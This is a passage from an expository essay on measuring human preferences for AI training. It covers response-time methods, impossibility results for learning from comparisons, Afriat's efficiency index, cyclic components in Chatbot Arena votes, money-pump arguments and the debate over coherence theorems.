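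*Time Will Tell* describes a method with weaker assumptions. Suppose Nora picks A over B 80 percent of the time and A over D equally often, and the noise is symmetric around its average. The fastest quarter of her choices of A took up to 2 seconds against B, but only up to 1 second against D. The utility gap between A and D must then be larger than the gap between A and B, so we can infer that she prefers B to D without asking her to compare them.

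She picks the other flat on the 20 percent of occasions when her momentary preference for A drops below zero. Because the noise is symmetric, her preference is more than twice its average strength on another 20 percent. Those are her fastest choices of A, and they make up a quarter of the 80 percent of occasions when she picks A. The slowest of them therefore shows how long she takes when her preference is exactly twice its average strength.

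These methods assume that time depends on strength of preference in the same way for every question. In the drift-diffusion model, a more cautious person has a higher threshold, and doubling the threshold halves the strength that the calculation above returns. A reader can spot a spelling mistake at once but may need several minutes to work out that medical advice is dangerous, so response times would make the spelling mistake look more important.

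*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether response times can show how strongly people prefer one AI response to another. The method trains a reward model to put a larger gap between the scores of two responses when an annotator chose between them faster. It compares times only within one annotator's answers, because some people work faster than others. With simulated times, the method needed 61 to 83 percent as much data to match a standard Bradley–Terry model. With real times from 227 crowdworkers, it performed poorly, perhaps because the recorded times also included rating and justifying each choice.

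Agreement among the four people who judged each pair worked better as a measure of strength, and using it raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. But agreement shows how many people share a preference, not how strong it is, and all four would probably agree about the spelling mistake too.

### Two impossibility results for AI training

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the best model from comparisons between answers alone. Suppose one model gives the better answer to a medical question and another gives the better answer to a question about poetry. Two developers agree about which answer to each question is better, but one cares more about medicine and the other about poetry. Their comparisons are identical no matter how many they make, so any method picks the same model for both developers, and one of them gets the wrong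 model.

The theorem doesn't depend on people disagreeing. A method that serves only the first developer has the same underdetermination problem, because her data fit the second developer's preferences as well as her own.

The problem is that the gaps between answers to different questions have no common unit. The lack of a common zero point doesn't matter here, since adding 10 to the score of every answer to the medical question would raise both models' scores equally. Comparing whole models would supply a common unit, but Whitfill and Slocum think a single comparison of that kind might take a person weeks.

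Training can improve a model's fit to some comparisons while worsening its fit to others. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 comparisons during a direct preference optimization (DPO) run, the average fit improved, but 27 of the comparisons fitted worse than at the start.

In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) show how large the loss can be. They treat a language model as a collection of strategies for answering queries, and training as choosing when to use each one. Since the model can't recognize the ideal strategy for every query, it has to use the same one for many of them. Training then resembles an election in which the queries are voters and the strategies are candidates. Each query's vote is a ranking of the strategies by how well they answer it.

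Their simplest example has three strategies and three queries that the model can't tell apart. These utilities fit it:

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Unusual | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The careful strategy is best overall, although it never ranks first. If first place earns 2 points and second place 1, the direct strategy gets 4 points, the careful one 3 and the unusual one 2. Standard RLHF is equivalent to this scoring method, known in voting theory as the Borda count, so it picks the direct strategy.

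A different method that uses only rankings could pick the careful strategy, but it would make the wrong choice in other cases. If the careful strategy were worth 0.1 on each query instead of 0.9, its total would be 0.3, against 2 for the direct strategy. The rankings would be the same, so the method would still pick the careful strategy.

Zhao and colleagues prove that this problem affects every pretrained model and every training method, as long as there are far more queries than strategies or internal categories for queries. Even with unlimited, noiseless comparisons, for some utilities the trained model is worse than the best achievable one by a factor, called the distortion, that grows with the square root of the number of strategies.

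A simplified version of their proof shows where the square root comes from. Suppose there are 100 strategies, and the queries fall into 10 equal groups that the model can't tell apart. In each group, a different strategy ranks first. Whatever the training method does, it must use at least one of these 10 strategies for no more than a tenth of the queries. Now suppose this neglected strategy is worth 1 in its own group, where the others are worth almost nothing, and every strategy is worth about 0.01 on all other queries. The trained model's average utility is at most

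0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019

Using the neglected strategy for everything would give

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

which is nearly six times as much. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the same calculation gives a factor of about 51. The rankings don't show which group has so much at stake.

Noise in the comparisons may help, depending on its form. If it follows the usual Bradley–Terry formula, choice frequencies show the gaps in utility, and a method with enough data can find the best model. But if the odds equal the ratio of the utilities, as with Luce's weights, utilities of 2 and 1 produce the same odds as 200 and 100, so the frequencies don't show where the stakes are high. Zhao and colleagues prove that the distortion can then grow in proportion to the number of strategies. Avoiding this distortion therefore depends on a formula that the comparisons can't confirm.

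The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't show how much ordinary training loses. To illustrate the problem in practice, Zhao and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to act as an annotator and choose between two correct answers to each of 50 math and reasoning questions. It usually preferred an answer that went straight to the solution over one that backtracked, although backtracking helps models catch mistakes on hard problems. Human annotators might choose differently, and the researchers didn't train a model on these judgments.

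They also point to a possible remedy from voting theory. A limited number of numerical ratings can keep the distortion below a fixed level, provided the ratings reflect the true utilities. The number of ratings grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies.

### Asking people how much they care

Annotators often mark a response as slightly or clearly better. In the experiment by Kaufmann and colleagues, using these labels raised the benchmark score by only 0.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) treats such labels as ordered levels and learns how large a gap in score corresponds to each one. Its models predicted the label to within one level about 85 percent of the time. But the labels only have an order, so they don't show whether "clearly better" means twice or fifty times as much as "slightly better".

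In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues propose asking which of two preferences is stronger. Nora might say that she prefers A to B more strongly than B to C. Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet showed in 1955 that such comparisons can determine a cardinal utility function if they satisfy suitable axioms. Chittepu and colleagues got better responses from models trained this way, but AI evaluators supplied the labels. We don't yet know how consistently people can compare a preference about medical advice with one about spelling.

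Whitfill and Slocum used money as the measure, because €5 is worth five times as much as €1 if money has a constant value to the person. They asked annotators for the most they would pay to get the better of two responses instead of the worse. Five people gave more than 25,000 judgments, though nobody actually had to pay. Some judgments compared each improvement with a reference improvement instead of money. An annotator valued getting a full answer about data structures instead of a bare error code at 6.34, but valued a slightly more formal explanation of "nuclear family" at only 0.13.

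The researchers then adapted DPO so that the difference between the model's implicit scores for two responses matches the stated amount. They proved that, with enough accurate amounts, maximizing a score fitted this way always selects the best model. They compared the adapted method with ordinary DPO in three experiments.

In the first experiment, the two candidate models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could also say which model they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, the adapted method favored the preferred model 90 percent of the time, while ordinary DPO did so 83 percent of the time. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92 and 33 percent, which add up to more than 100 because either choice counted as correct when the annotator was indifferent. This is the most direct evidence that stated amounts help, but the annotators may have reached their overall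 verdicts by adding up their own amounts. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded one whose pilot results were promising, which makes a favorable outcome more likely.

In the second experiment, a reward model, rather than people, supplied exact strengths, and the adapted method's average reward was 50 percent higher. This shows that knowing the strengths is useful, but not that people can state them accurately.

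The third experiment used the annotators' amounts to train a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | With stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, only differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

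The adapted method did better on substance and worse on style, as one would expect if the amounts reflect importance. But most of the gains are small, and Whitfill and Slocum report no significance tests for them. They also compared the annotators with one another on a small separate set and found only about 67 percent agreement.

A euro is also worth more to some people than to others. Suppose one annotator offers €1, €2 and €9 for three improvements, and another offers €10, €20 and €90. The second may care ten times as much or may simply be richer, and the amounts don't show which. Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by their standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread), which makes these two annotators identical. This is the right correction if they differ only in wealth, but it also removes any difference in how much they care.

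Comparing amounts from the same person avoids this problem but leaves others. Hypothetical offers tend to exceed real ones, typically by about a third in a 2005 review by Murphy and colleagues. Overstating every amount by a third would not affect the comparison, because only the relative sizes matter. But people may overstate some kinds of improvement more than others, just as they overpriced long shots in the experiments with bets.

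The amounts also measure what an improvement is worth to the annotator, who usually has less at stake than the person who asked the question. A healthy annotator may offer little to correct a mistake about a dangerous drug combination that the user may be about to take. Annotators could instead estimate what the correction is worth to the user, but then the amounts would depend on how well annotators understand the user's situation.

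## How much of human choice does the best single function miss?

No single utility function exactly fits choices that form cycles, change with the menu or violate the independence axiom. One function may still come close, and researchers have measured how close in three ways. Some economists convert a shopper's inconsistencies into a share of her budget. Others compare a theory's predictions with the best predictions anyone could make from the same information. Statisticians calculate how much of a set of comparisons forms cycles. The three measures use different units, so a gap of 12 percent on one isn't necessarily worse than a gap of 5 percent on another.

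### Afriat's theorem

The representation theorems need a person's preferences over every possible option, but a shopper makes only a limited number of purchases. In 1967, Sydney Afriat worked out the conditions under which some utility function fits all of those purchases.

Suppose Nora spends €10 a week on fruit. In the first week, apples cost €0.50 and oranges €1, and she buys 4 apples and 8 oranges. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and she buys 10 apples.

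| Bag of fruit | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 apples and 8 oranges | €10 (bought) | €8 |
| 10 apples | €5 | €10 (bought) |

In the first week, Nora could have bought the ten apples for €5 and spent the other €5 on more fruit. If she always prefers more fruit to less, she must prefer the mixed bag to the ten apples. In the second week, she could have bought the mixed bag and had €2 left, so she must prefer the ten apples. No utility function that rises with the amount of fruit can explain both choices.

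Afriat proved that only contradictions like this one, including those that run through a longer chain of purchases, can prevent a utility function from fitting a finite list of purchases. If the list contains none, some continuous utility function that rises with every quantity makes each purchase the best one the shopper could afford.

Passing this test means little if there are few purchases. Nora's two budget lines cross at about 6.7 apples and 6.7 oranges. She contradicts herself only if she buys fewer than 6.7 of the 20 apples she could afford in the first week and fewer than 6.7 of the 20 oranges she could afford in the second. If fruit could be divided, someone who picked a random point on each line would do both with probability 1/3 × 1/3, and so would pass the test 89 percent of the time without having any preferences.

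### The share of a budget

Afriat's critical cost efficiency index measures how serious the contradictions are. Normally, buying one bag shows that Nora prefers it to any other bag she could have afforded. The index counts only the bags that would have cost at most a fraction e of what she spent. Lowering e discards more of the evidence, and the index is the level of e at which the contradictions disappear. The mixed bag would have cost 80 percent of Nora's budget in the second week, so once e drops below 0.8, her second purchase no longer shows that she preferred the ten apples to the mixed bag. Her index is therefore 0.8. Someone who never contradicts herself has an index of 1.

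Economists often say that a person with an index of 0.8 wastes 20 percent of her income. Echenique (2021) disputes this in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*. The numbers in the fruit example come from that paper. If Nora had bought each bag in the other week, she would have had the same fruit for €13 instead of €20, a saving of 35 percent. Saying that she wasted money also assumes she had a goal she could have reached for less money, but no utility function fits her purchases, so none can define that goal.

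Polisson and Quah (2024) give a more careful reading in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*. An index of 0.8 means that for some utility function, Nora could never have done better than she did while spending 20 percent less. It also means that for every utility function, there is at least one purchase where she could have done as well with almost 20 percent less. The index therefore describes her worst purchase, judged by whichever utility function makes that purchase look best.

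*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) applied the index to 1,182 Dutch adults, who each divided points between two accounts 25 times at different exchange rates. A computer then picked one of the two accounts, each with a 50 percent chance, and the points in it were worth €0.25 each if that round counted toward payment. The index averaged 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 percent on average to remove a person's contradictions.

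About 23 percent of people had no contradictions, and 45 percent had an index above 0.95, a common but arbitrary threshold. Luck can't explain these results. When Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 people choosing at random from each of the 25 budgets, every one of them contradicted themselves, and their average index was 0.659. The researchers also found that a single utility function could fit, on average, at most about 22 of a real person's 25 choices.

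These figures allow for any utility function that rises with the points, including one that assigns more value to points in the blue account because it is blue. Since both accounts were equally likely to pay out, swapping the points between them should not change the value of a function that depends only on money and risk. To test this, Choi and colleagues added a copy of every choice with the two accounts swapped. The average index fell to 0.733, which means the necessary cut in the budgets rose from 12 to 27 percent.

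The index is a poor measure of how many choices a function misses. Echenique describes two shoppers who each have two sets of tastes. One follows the same set in nine purchases out of ten, and the other alternates between them. Both have an index of 0.8, because the index depends on the size of the contradictions and not on how often they occur. Murphy and Banerjee (2015) point out in *A caveat for the application of the critical cost efficiency index* that the index can equal 1 even when the choices violate Afriat's condition. A high index also doesn't show that the fitted function would predict the next purchase.

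### The share of predictable variation

If Nora picks flat A over flat B 73 percent of the time, nobody who knows only which flats are on offer can predict her choice correctly more than 73 percent of the time. A theory's error therefore has to be compared with the lowest error anyone could achieve. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define a theory's completeness as

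(naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

A theory that does no better than a naive rule scores 0 percent, and one that captures everything predictable scores 100 percent.

They applied this to an experiment in which 179 people stated, for each of 25 lotteries, the guaranteed sum that was worth as much to them as the lottery. The naive rule predicts that people value a lottery at its average winnings. To estimate the lowest achievable error, the researchers predicted each lottery's value from other people's average answer for it. Cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 version with distorted probabilities, was 95 percent complete. Its mean squared error was 67.4, compared with 99.7 for expected utility with a one-parameter utility function. A more flexible utility function might have narrowed that gap, but much of what the simple one missed was predictable.

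Both prospect theory and the benchmark made the same prediction for everyone facing a given lottery, so the 95 percent figure doesn't measure how well the theory describes any particular person. Differences between people counted as noise, and that noise makes up nearly all of the remaining error.

A theory can also score well because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything, and *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) raises this possibility about prospect theory. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) reports that a version with only two adjustable parameters was nearly as complete as the full theory, while ruling out many more patterns of behavior. But *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) attributes about a third of the theory's completeness to fitting the parameters to the data at hand. With parameters drawn at random from the permitted range, both prospect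 theory and expected utility predicted worse than guessing the midpoint of a lottery's two prizes. Prospect theory's success therefore comes from both its structure and its fitted parameter values.

Completeness also depends on which lotteries the experimenters choose. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues published a much larger study of almost 10,000 pairs of gambles. With that much data, models in which a gamble's value depended on the gamble it was paired with predicted choices better than models that valued each gamble separately. A study in which people valued 25 lotteries one at a time could not have shown this.

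### Splitting comparisons into scores and cycles

The third measure suits the data that developers use to train reward models. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal A's score minus B's. If we add the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A, each score is added once and subtracted once, so the total is zero. Any other total means that no scores fit exactly. In Nora's imagined cycle among three flats, she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A 70 percent of the time each, so each log-odds is 0.85 and the total is 2.54.

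*Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) uses this fact to split any set of comparisons into two parts. The first part is the set of score differences that best fits the observed log-odds by least squares. The remainder is the cyclic component. If three options are compared equally often, the cyclic component for each pair is a third of the sum of the log-odds around the circle.

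*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which the part of choice that a single utility function misses has serious consequences. The log-odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for A over C and 5 for B over C, all multiplied by the same small number. In units of that number, the total around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A is 1 + 5 − 1 = 5, so the cyclic component is 5/3 for each pair.

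| Comparison | Log-odds | Part that scores express | Cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | −0.67 | 1.67 |
| B over C | 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| C over A | −1 | −2.67 | 1.67 |

The best-fitting scores are 2.67 for A, 3.33 for B and 0 for C. Most people prefer A to B and A to C, but B scores highest because its large margin over C raises its score more than its narrow loss to A lowers it.

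The small multiplier matters only because the least-squares split approximates the Bradley–Terry fit best when choices are close to even. The reversal also occurs with larger multipliers. If the multiplier is 0.4, people choose A over B 60 percent of the time, A over C 60 percent and B over C 88 percent, but the best Bradley–Terry fit predicts that they choose A over B only 47 percent of the time.

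This example has a cyclic component even though the majorities are transitive. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, work out when majorities form a cycle. For three options with evenly spaced scores, a cycle requires a cyclic component more than twice the gap between neighboring scores. Counting cyclic majorities, as in the experiments on transitivity, can therefore miss distortions large enough to change the fitted ranking.

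Cycles may also affect only part of a ranking. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a group of gourmets whose preferences might form one cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all of them prefer anything in the second set to anything in the first. Scores would then be reliable for choosing between the sets but not within them.

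### Differences that people overlook

Xing explains the reversal by limited attention. In his model, the log-odds equal the difference in value a person would see after careful thought, multiplied by the attention she gives it. Suppose A is truly worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. The example's log-odds follow if attention is 1 for A against B, 0.5 for A against C, and 5 for B against C. Perhaps C contains an obvious blunder that B avoids, while A's advantages take time to notice.

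If people are equally attentive to every pair of responses, their attention only changes the unit of the scores, which does no harm. If attention varies, an even split of votes can mean either that two responses are equally good or that people overlooked a large difference. A reward model gives the two responses similar scores in both cases. The second case is more worrying when a fluent answer contains a subtle but dangerous mistake.

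More votes of the same kind don't resolve the ambiguity, because log-odds of 1 could come from a difference of 1 with attention of 1, or from a difference of 10 with attention of 0.1. Even finding out which response is better takes many votes when the product of attention and the difference is small. If that product is 0.1, people choose the better response 52.5 percent of the time, and any method needs at least 324 votes to keep the risk of a wrong answer below 5 percent. Halving attention raises the minimum to about 1,300.

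Some of these problems produce no cycles. If annotators give a bonus to every response in a familiar format, the scores can include that bonus exactly. The comparisons then pass the cycle test, but the fitted function still rewards format over substance.

Xing also reanalyzed an experiment in which 25 people judged, more than 31,000 times in all, which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true differences. The effect of the same difference on people's log-odds varied sixfold from person to person. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but the time it took carried some, since the average fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. Because people were judging angles rather than expressing preferences, the experiment shows that such variation is possible but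 not how much of it there is in AI training data.

### Votes between chatbots

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors ask two anonymous AI models a question and vote for the better answer. The site uses the votes to build a leaderboard with one Bradley–Terry score per model. Xing tested whether such scores can fit the votes, using 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models, excluding ties.

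The cyclic component made up 4.2 percent of the squared log-odds, weighted by the number of votes. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5 percent on average, and 4.2 percent or more less than 1 percent of the time. The best scores lost 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or about 0.0013 bits after correcting for noise. A vote between two evenly matched models carries one bit. Predicting 50 percent for every pair when the true figure was 52 percent would also lose 0.0013 bits per vote.

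The test rejects a single score per model, but it doesn't show that any individual voter has cyclic preferences, because the votes pool many people and questions. The result also depends on how ties are counted. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for each model, the evidence for excess cycles was no longer significant at the 5 percent level. The estimated excess was largest for coding questions and absent for mathematical ones, but there were too few votes to establish either pattern.

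Bakshi and colleagues found a more specific misfit in a larger set of 1.8 million votes on 129 models. Votes between related models were more lopsided than the models' scores implied. For two versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as the scores implied, which turns a predicted win rate of 70 percent into 76 percent. The multiplier was 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B beat its smaller sibling, Llama 3 8B, in 64.7 percent of 7,797 votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3 percent.

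This matches the example of the two buses. Near-copies share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so the few remaining differences decide the vote. Pairs with similar wording also tended to get more decisive votes. If limited attention were the only cause, models that are hard to tell apart should get votes closer to even. This counts against attention as the main source of the misfit, though people may still overlook subtle errors in individual answers. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, which are less precise than the first set but consistent with it.

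How ties are treated affects the size of the result. Related models tie more often than unrelated ones. When Bakshi and colleagues kept all the ties and used a statistical model that allows for them, the multiplier for versions fell from 1.37 to 1.21, and the other two multipliers hardly changed.

Correcting for relatedness barely changed the leaderboard. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.9999, and no two related models swapped places. On new votes, the correction improved predictions by about 0.1 percent, mostly by predicting ties better. More flexible statistical models, including some that can represent cycles, improved predictions even less and did worse on pairs that were not in their training data. So although single scores are demonstrably wrong, they miss little that could be predicted about the average vote.

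It is still unclear whether reward models have the same problem. They score individual responses to one prompt, not whole models across many prompts, so some of the causes may not apply. But they are often trained on comparisons of two responses from the same model, which are near-copies of each other. In human comparisons of summaries, Bakshi and colleagues found a multiplier of 1.17 for such pairs, but the effect was not clear in the training portion of the data alone.

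### Small on average, but concentrated

In the Arena votes, the scores mainly get comparisons between related models wrong, such as two versions of the same model. For unrelated models, head-to-head results almost exactly matched those implied by shared opponents. About 89 percent of the votes were between unrelated models, so errors on related pairs hardly affected the average or the leaderboard. But a company deciding whether a new version is better than the old one needs one of those related comparisons, and more votes against other models won't correct the error. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, the win rate predicted from such indirect votes was about 2.5 percentage points off however many there were, while about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate it to within 3 points.

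A function with an average loss as small as Xing's can still make serious errors in rare cases. Suppose it predicts 99.9 percent of comparisons perfectly and all of its loss comes from the remaining 0.1 percent. With an average loss of 0.0013 bits, people could choose one response 90 percent of the time in those cases while the function predicts 27 percent. The average also weights every comparison equally, regardless of the stakes.

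None of the three measures limits the error on options that nobody has compared. Afriat's index covers the worst purchase in the data but not purchases outside it, and completeness and the loss in bits are averages over the lotteries or pairs that researchers included. A low average error therefore supports using a utility function to predict ordinary choices much more than it supports maximizing the function, since maximizing can lead to the options where the function is most wrong.

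## When choices break the axioms, are they mistakes?

Measures of misfit count every departure from a utility function equally, whether it was a slip or reflects something the person cares about. Suppose Nora turns down a good gamble for a certain prize, then takes the riskier option in a related pair, as in the Allais paradox. She may hate the thought of ending up with nothing after giving up a sure thing. If so, a program that fits one utility function to her choices and gambles on her behalf would ignore something she values. But if she was drawn to the word "certain" and didn't notice how the two pairs were related, removing the inconsistency would help her. Her choices are the same either way, so they don't show how much is lost by using one utility function.

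### The money pump

One way to show that a preference is a mistake is to show that it leaves the person worse off by her own standards. Suppose Nora prefers flat A to B, B to C, and C to A, and has a lease on A. A letting agent offers to swap A for C, and she accepts because she prefers C. She then swaps C for B because she prefers B. Finally, he offers her A in exchange for B and a €10 fee. If she prefers A to B by enough to cover the fee, she accepts that too. She now has the flat she started with and €10 less, and the agent can repeat the same swaps.

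Gustafsson concedes in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that this version fails against someone who knows all three offers in advance. Nora can reason backward. She would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave her with A and €10 less. She prefers C to that, so she would refuse the second offer. She therefore makes only the first swap, gets C and pays nothing.

Gustafsson defends the argument with a version in which the fee comes first. The agent makes up to three offers, and stops as soon as Nora accepts one:

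1. Pay €10 and keep flat A.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

If she refuses all three offers, she keeps A for free. But she knows she would accept the third, because she prefers C to A. Refusing the second would therefore get her C, and she prefers B to C, so she would accept the second. Refusing the first would therefore get her B, and she would rather have A with €10 less, so she accepts the first. This time, looking ahead leads her to pay €10 for a flat she could have kept for free.

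Nora could escape by resolving at the start to refuse every offer and keeping to that plan, which philosophers call resolute choice. But when the third offer comes, she has to turn down a flat she prefers to her own. Gustafsson holds that only the options still open should guide a choice, so the earlier plan gives her no reason to refuse. That premise is disputable, since people often keep resolutions and benefit from it. Still, if she refuses C whenever she has A, it is hard to say in what sense she prefers C to A.

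Nora is also unlikely ever to get these offers. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant, because whether her preferences are rational shouldn't depend on whom she happens to meet. But it is relevant to her welfare, because the cycle may not harm her if nobody exploits it, while a program that corrects it will change what she gets.

Even a successful money pump doesn't show which of the three preferences is the mistake. Reversing any one of them breaks the cycle, and each reversal gives a different ranking. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* makes the same point with pizza toppings, where any consistent ranking would stop a person from paying to end up with the topping they started with. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to a symmetrical cycle gives all three options equal scores instead of reversing a preference, and Nora may like that result less than any of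 the rankings.

### Why gaps are harder to exploit

Nora was also torn between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinetist, and a €500 raise for the law job didn't make her prefer it. Suppose she has the law job with the raise. A recruiter offers to swap it for the clarinet job, and then to swap that for the law job without the raise. She has no preference in either choice, so she might accept both offers and end up with her old job at lower pay. But she could also refuse the second offer and keep the clarinet job.

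*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) describes a policy that removes even this risk by never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. Once Nora has given up the law job with the raise, she won't accept it without the raise. The policy never makes her act against a preference, provided her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers. In the cycle among flats, by contrast, she could avoid the fee only by refusing something she preferred.

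Gustafsson has a longer sequence that puts more pressure on incomplete preferences. Nora starts with the law job. She can stop at any of the first three stages by accepting the offer, or go on to the next:

1. Keep the law job and pay €10.
2. Keep the law job and pay €20.
3. Take the clarinet job.
4. Either keep the law job for free, or take the clarinet job and pay €10.

Suppose these sums are too small to settle which career she prefers. At stage 4 she might choose either option. If she goes on from stage 3, she risks ending up with the clarinet job and a €10 fee, and she can't get anything she prefers to the clarinet job without a fee. A cautious person would therefore stop at stage 3. That makes stage 2 a choice between paying €20 for the law job and getting the clarinet job, and she might do either. If she goes on from stage 1, she risks a €20 fee and can't get anything she prefers to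 paying €10. If she is cautious, she will pay the €10, although she could have kept the law job for free.

Under Thornley's policy, going on is safe. Once Nora has refused to pay €10 for the law job, she won't pay €20 for it, and once she has refused the clarinet job, she won't pay to get it. Replying to a policy of this kind on an online forum, Gustafsson objected that it is resolute choice again, because an option no longer available shouldn't concern her. He added that avoiding money pumps can't justify the policy by itself, since complete preferences would avoid them too.

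The objection is weaker here than it was for cycles. Nora only has to let her past choices decide between options she doesn't rank, which is much less demanding than turning down something she prefers. The money-pump argument therefore gives her a better reason to revise cyclic preferences than to rank options she has left unranked.

Incomplete preferences do raise problems unrelated to exploitation. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two envelopes contains the law contract and which the clarinet contract, and somebody adds €10 to the left envelope. However the coin landed, Nora has no preference between their contents. Yet the left envelope offers the same chance of each career as the right one, plus €10. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she is rationally required to prefer the left envelope. On the opposing view, she may take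 either, because she knows she won't like the contents of the right one less. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, uses another puzzle about risk to ask whether rationality requires complete preferences after all.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

Writers on AI safety have often argued that advanced AI systems would be utility maximizers, citing "coherence theorems" as proof that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility risks ending up with less than it could have had. Thornley checked the theorems they cited and found that none proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem derive a utility function from axioms, and neither theorem is about losses. The complete class theorem does cover policies that are worse than an available alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

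A commenter replied with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for every switch between states of the world, and no circular series of switches makes it lose money. Then its preferences have no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than maximizing expected utility. The commenter acknowledged that assuming a price for every switch also assumes completeness. He agreed that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, but found that sense odd and thought that plain-English summaries of theorems always leave out some assumptions.

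Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, made a different argument, that an agent with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them. In their example, two people share a pizza and change the topping only if both agree. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy. David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but if they can only get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, John vetoes the swap to anchovy. They could agree in advance that each will give up a veto with some probability. With the right probabilities, they get anchovy as often as before, mushroom less often and pepperoni more often. When both give up their vetoes, the pair has a complete ranking.

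In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley blamed the loss on the veto rule. An agent that foresees both swaps can accept anchovy to get pepperoni, without completing its preferences. Wentworth answered that real agents seldom know which offers are coming. Thornley replied that an agent can treat an uncertain future offer as a lottery and apply the same policy.

Petersen (2023) supports Thornley in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* by proving that agents following a similar rule can avoid both sure losses and missed sure gains, even under uncertainty. The proofs allow gaps in preferences but not cycles that contain a strict preference. Petersen also shows that when unforeseen options come up, the agent never comes to rank some options, however many choices it makes.

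Agents may still face some pressure toward complete preferences, especially if they plan badly or can't foresee what they will be offered. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) argues for a pressure of this kind. But a pressure on agents in general is a poor reason for a developer to fill the gaps in Nora's preferences for her. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) goes further and rejects expected utility as a standard that rational people or AI systems have to meet.

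### Which violations people take back

Another approach is to ask people whether they stand by their choices. When Allais put his questions to Savage in 1952, Savage gave answers that violated his own theory. He later redescribed the options as a draw from 100 numbered tickets, which showed that the two pairs differ only on 89 of the tickets, and that within each pair both options pay the same on those 89. He then changed his second answer to the safer option and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

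Not everyone finds this persuasive. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people similar questions and then showed them arguments for and against their answers, but few changed their minds.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, ran a more systematic test with 110 people, most of them students at Ohio State University. Participants first saw abstract rules, illustrated with colored circles, and decided whether to let each rule determine their choices between lotteries or to make the choices themselves. Six of the rules were axioms and six were their opposites, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C over A". On average, about 85 percent accepted each axiom and 11 percent accepted each opposite. Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, many from earlier studies that had found violations of the axioms. Accepting an axiom didn't make people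 more likely to follow it.

Finally, the researchers showed each person where her choices conflicted with a rule she had accepted. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict as it was. Real money depended on both the original and revised decisions.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a rejected option doesn't change the choice | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
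| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence axiom | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Better chances of better prizes are preferable | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

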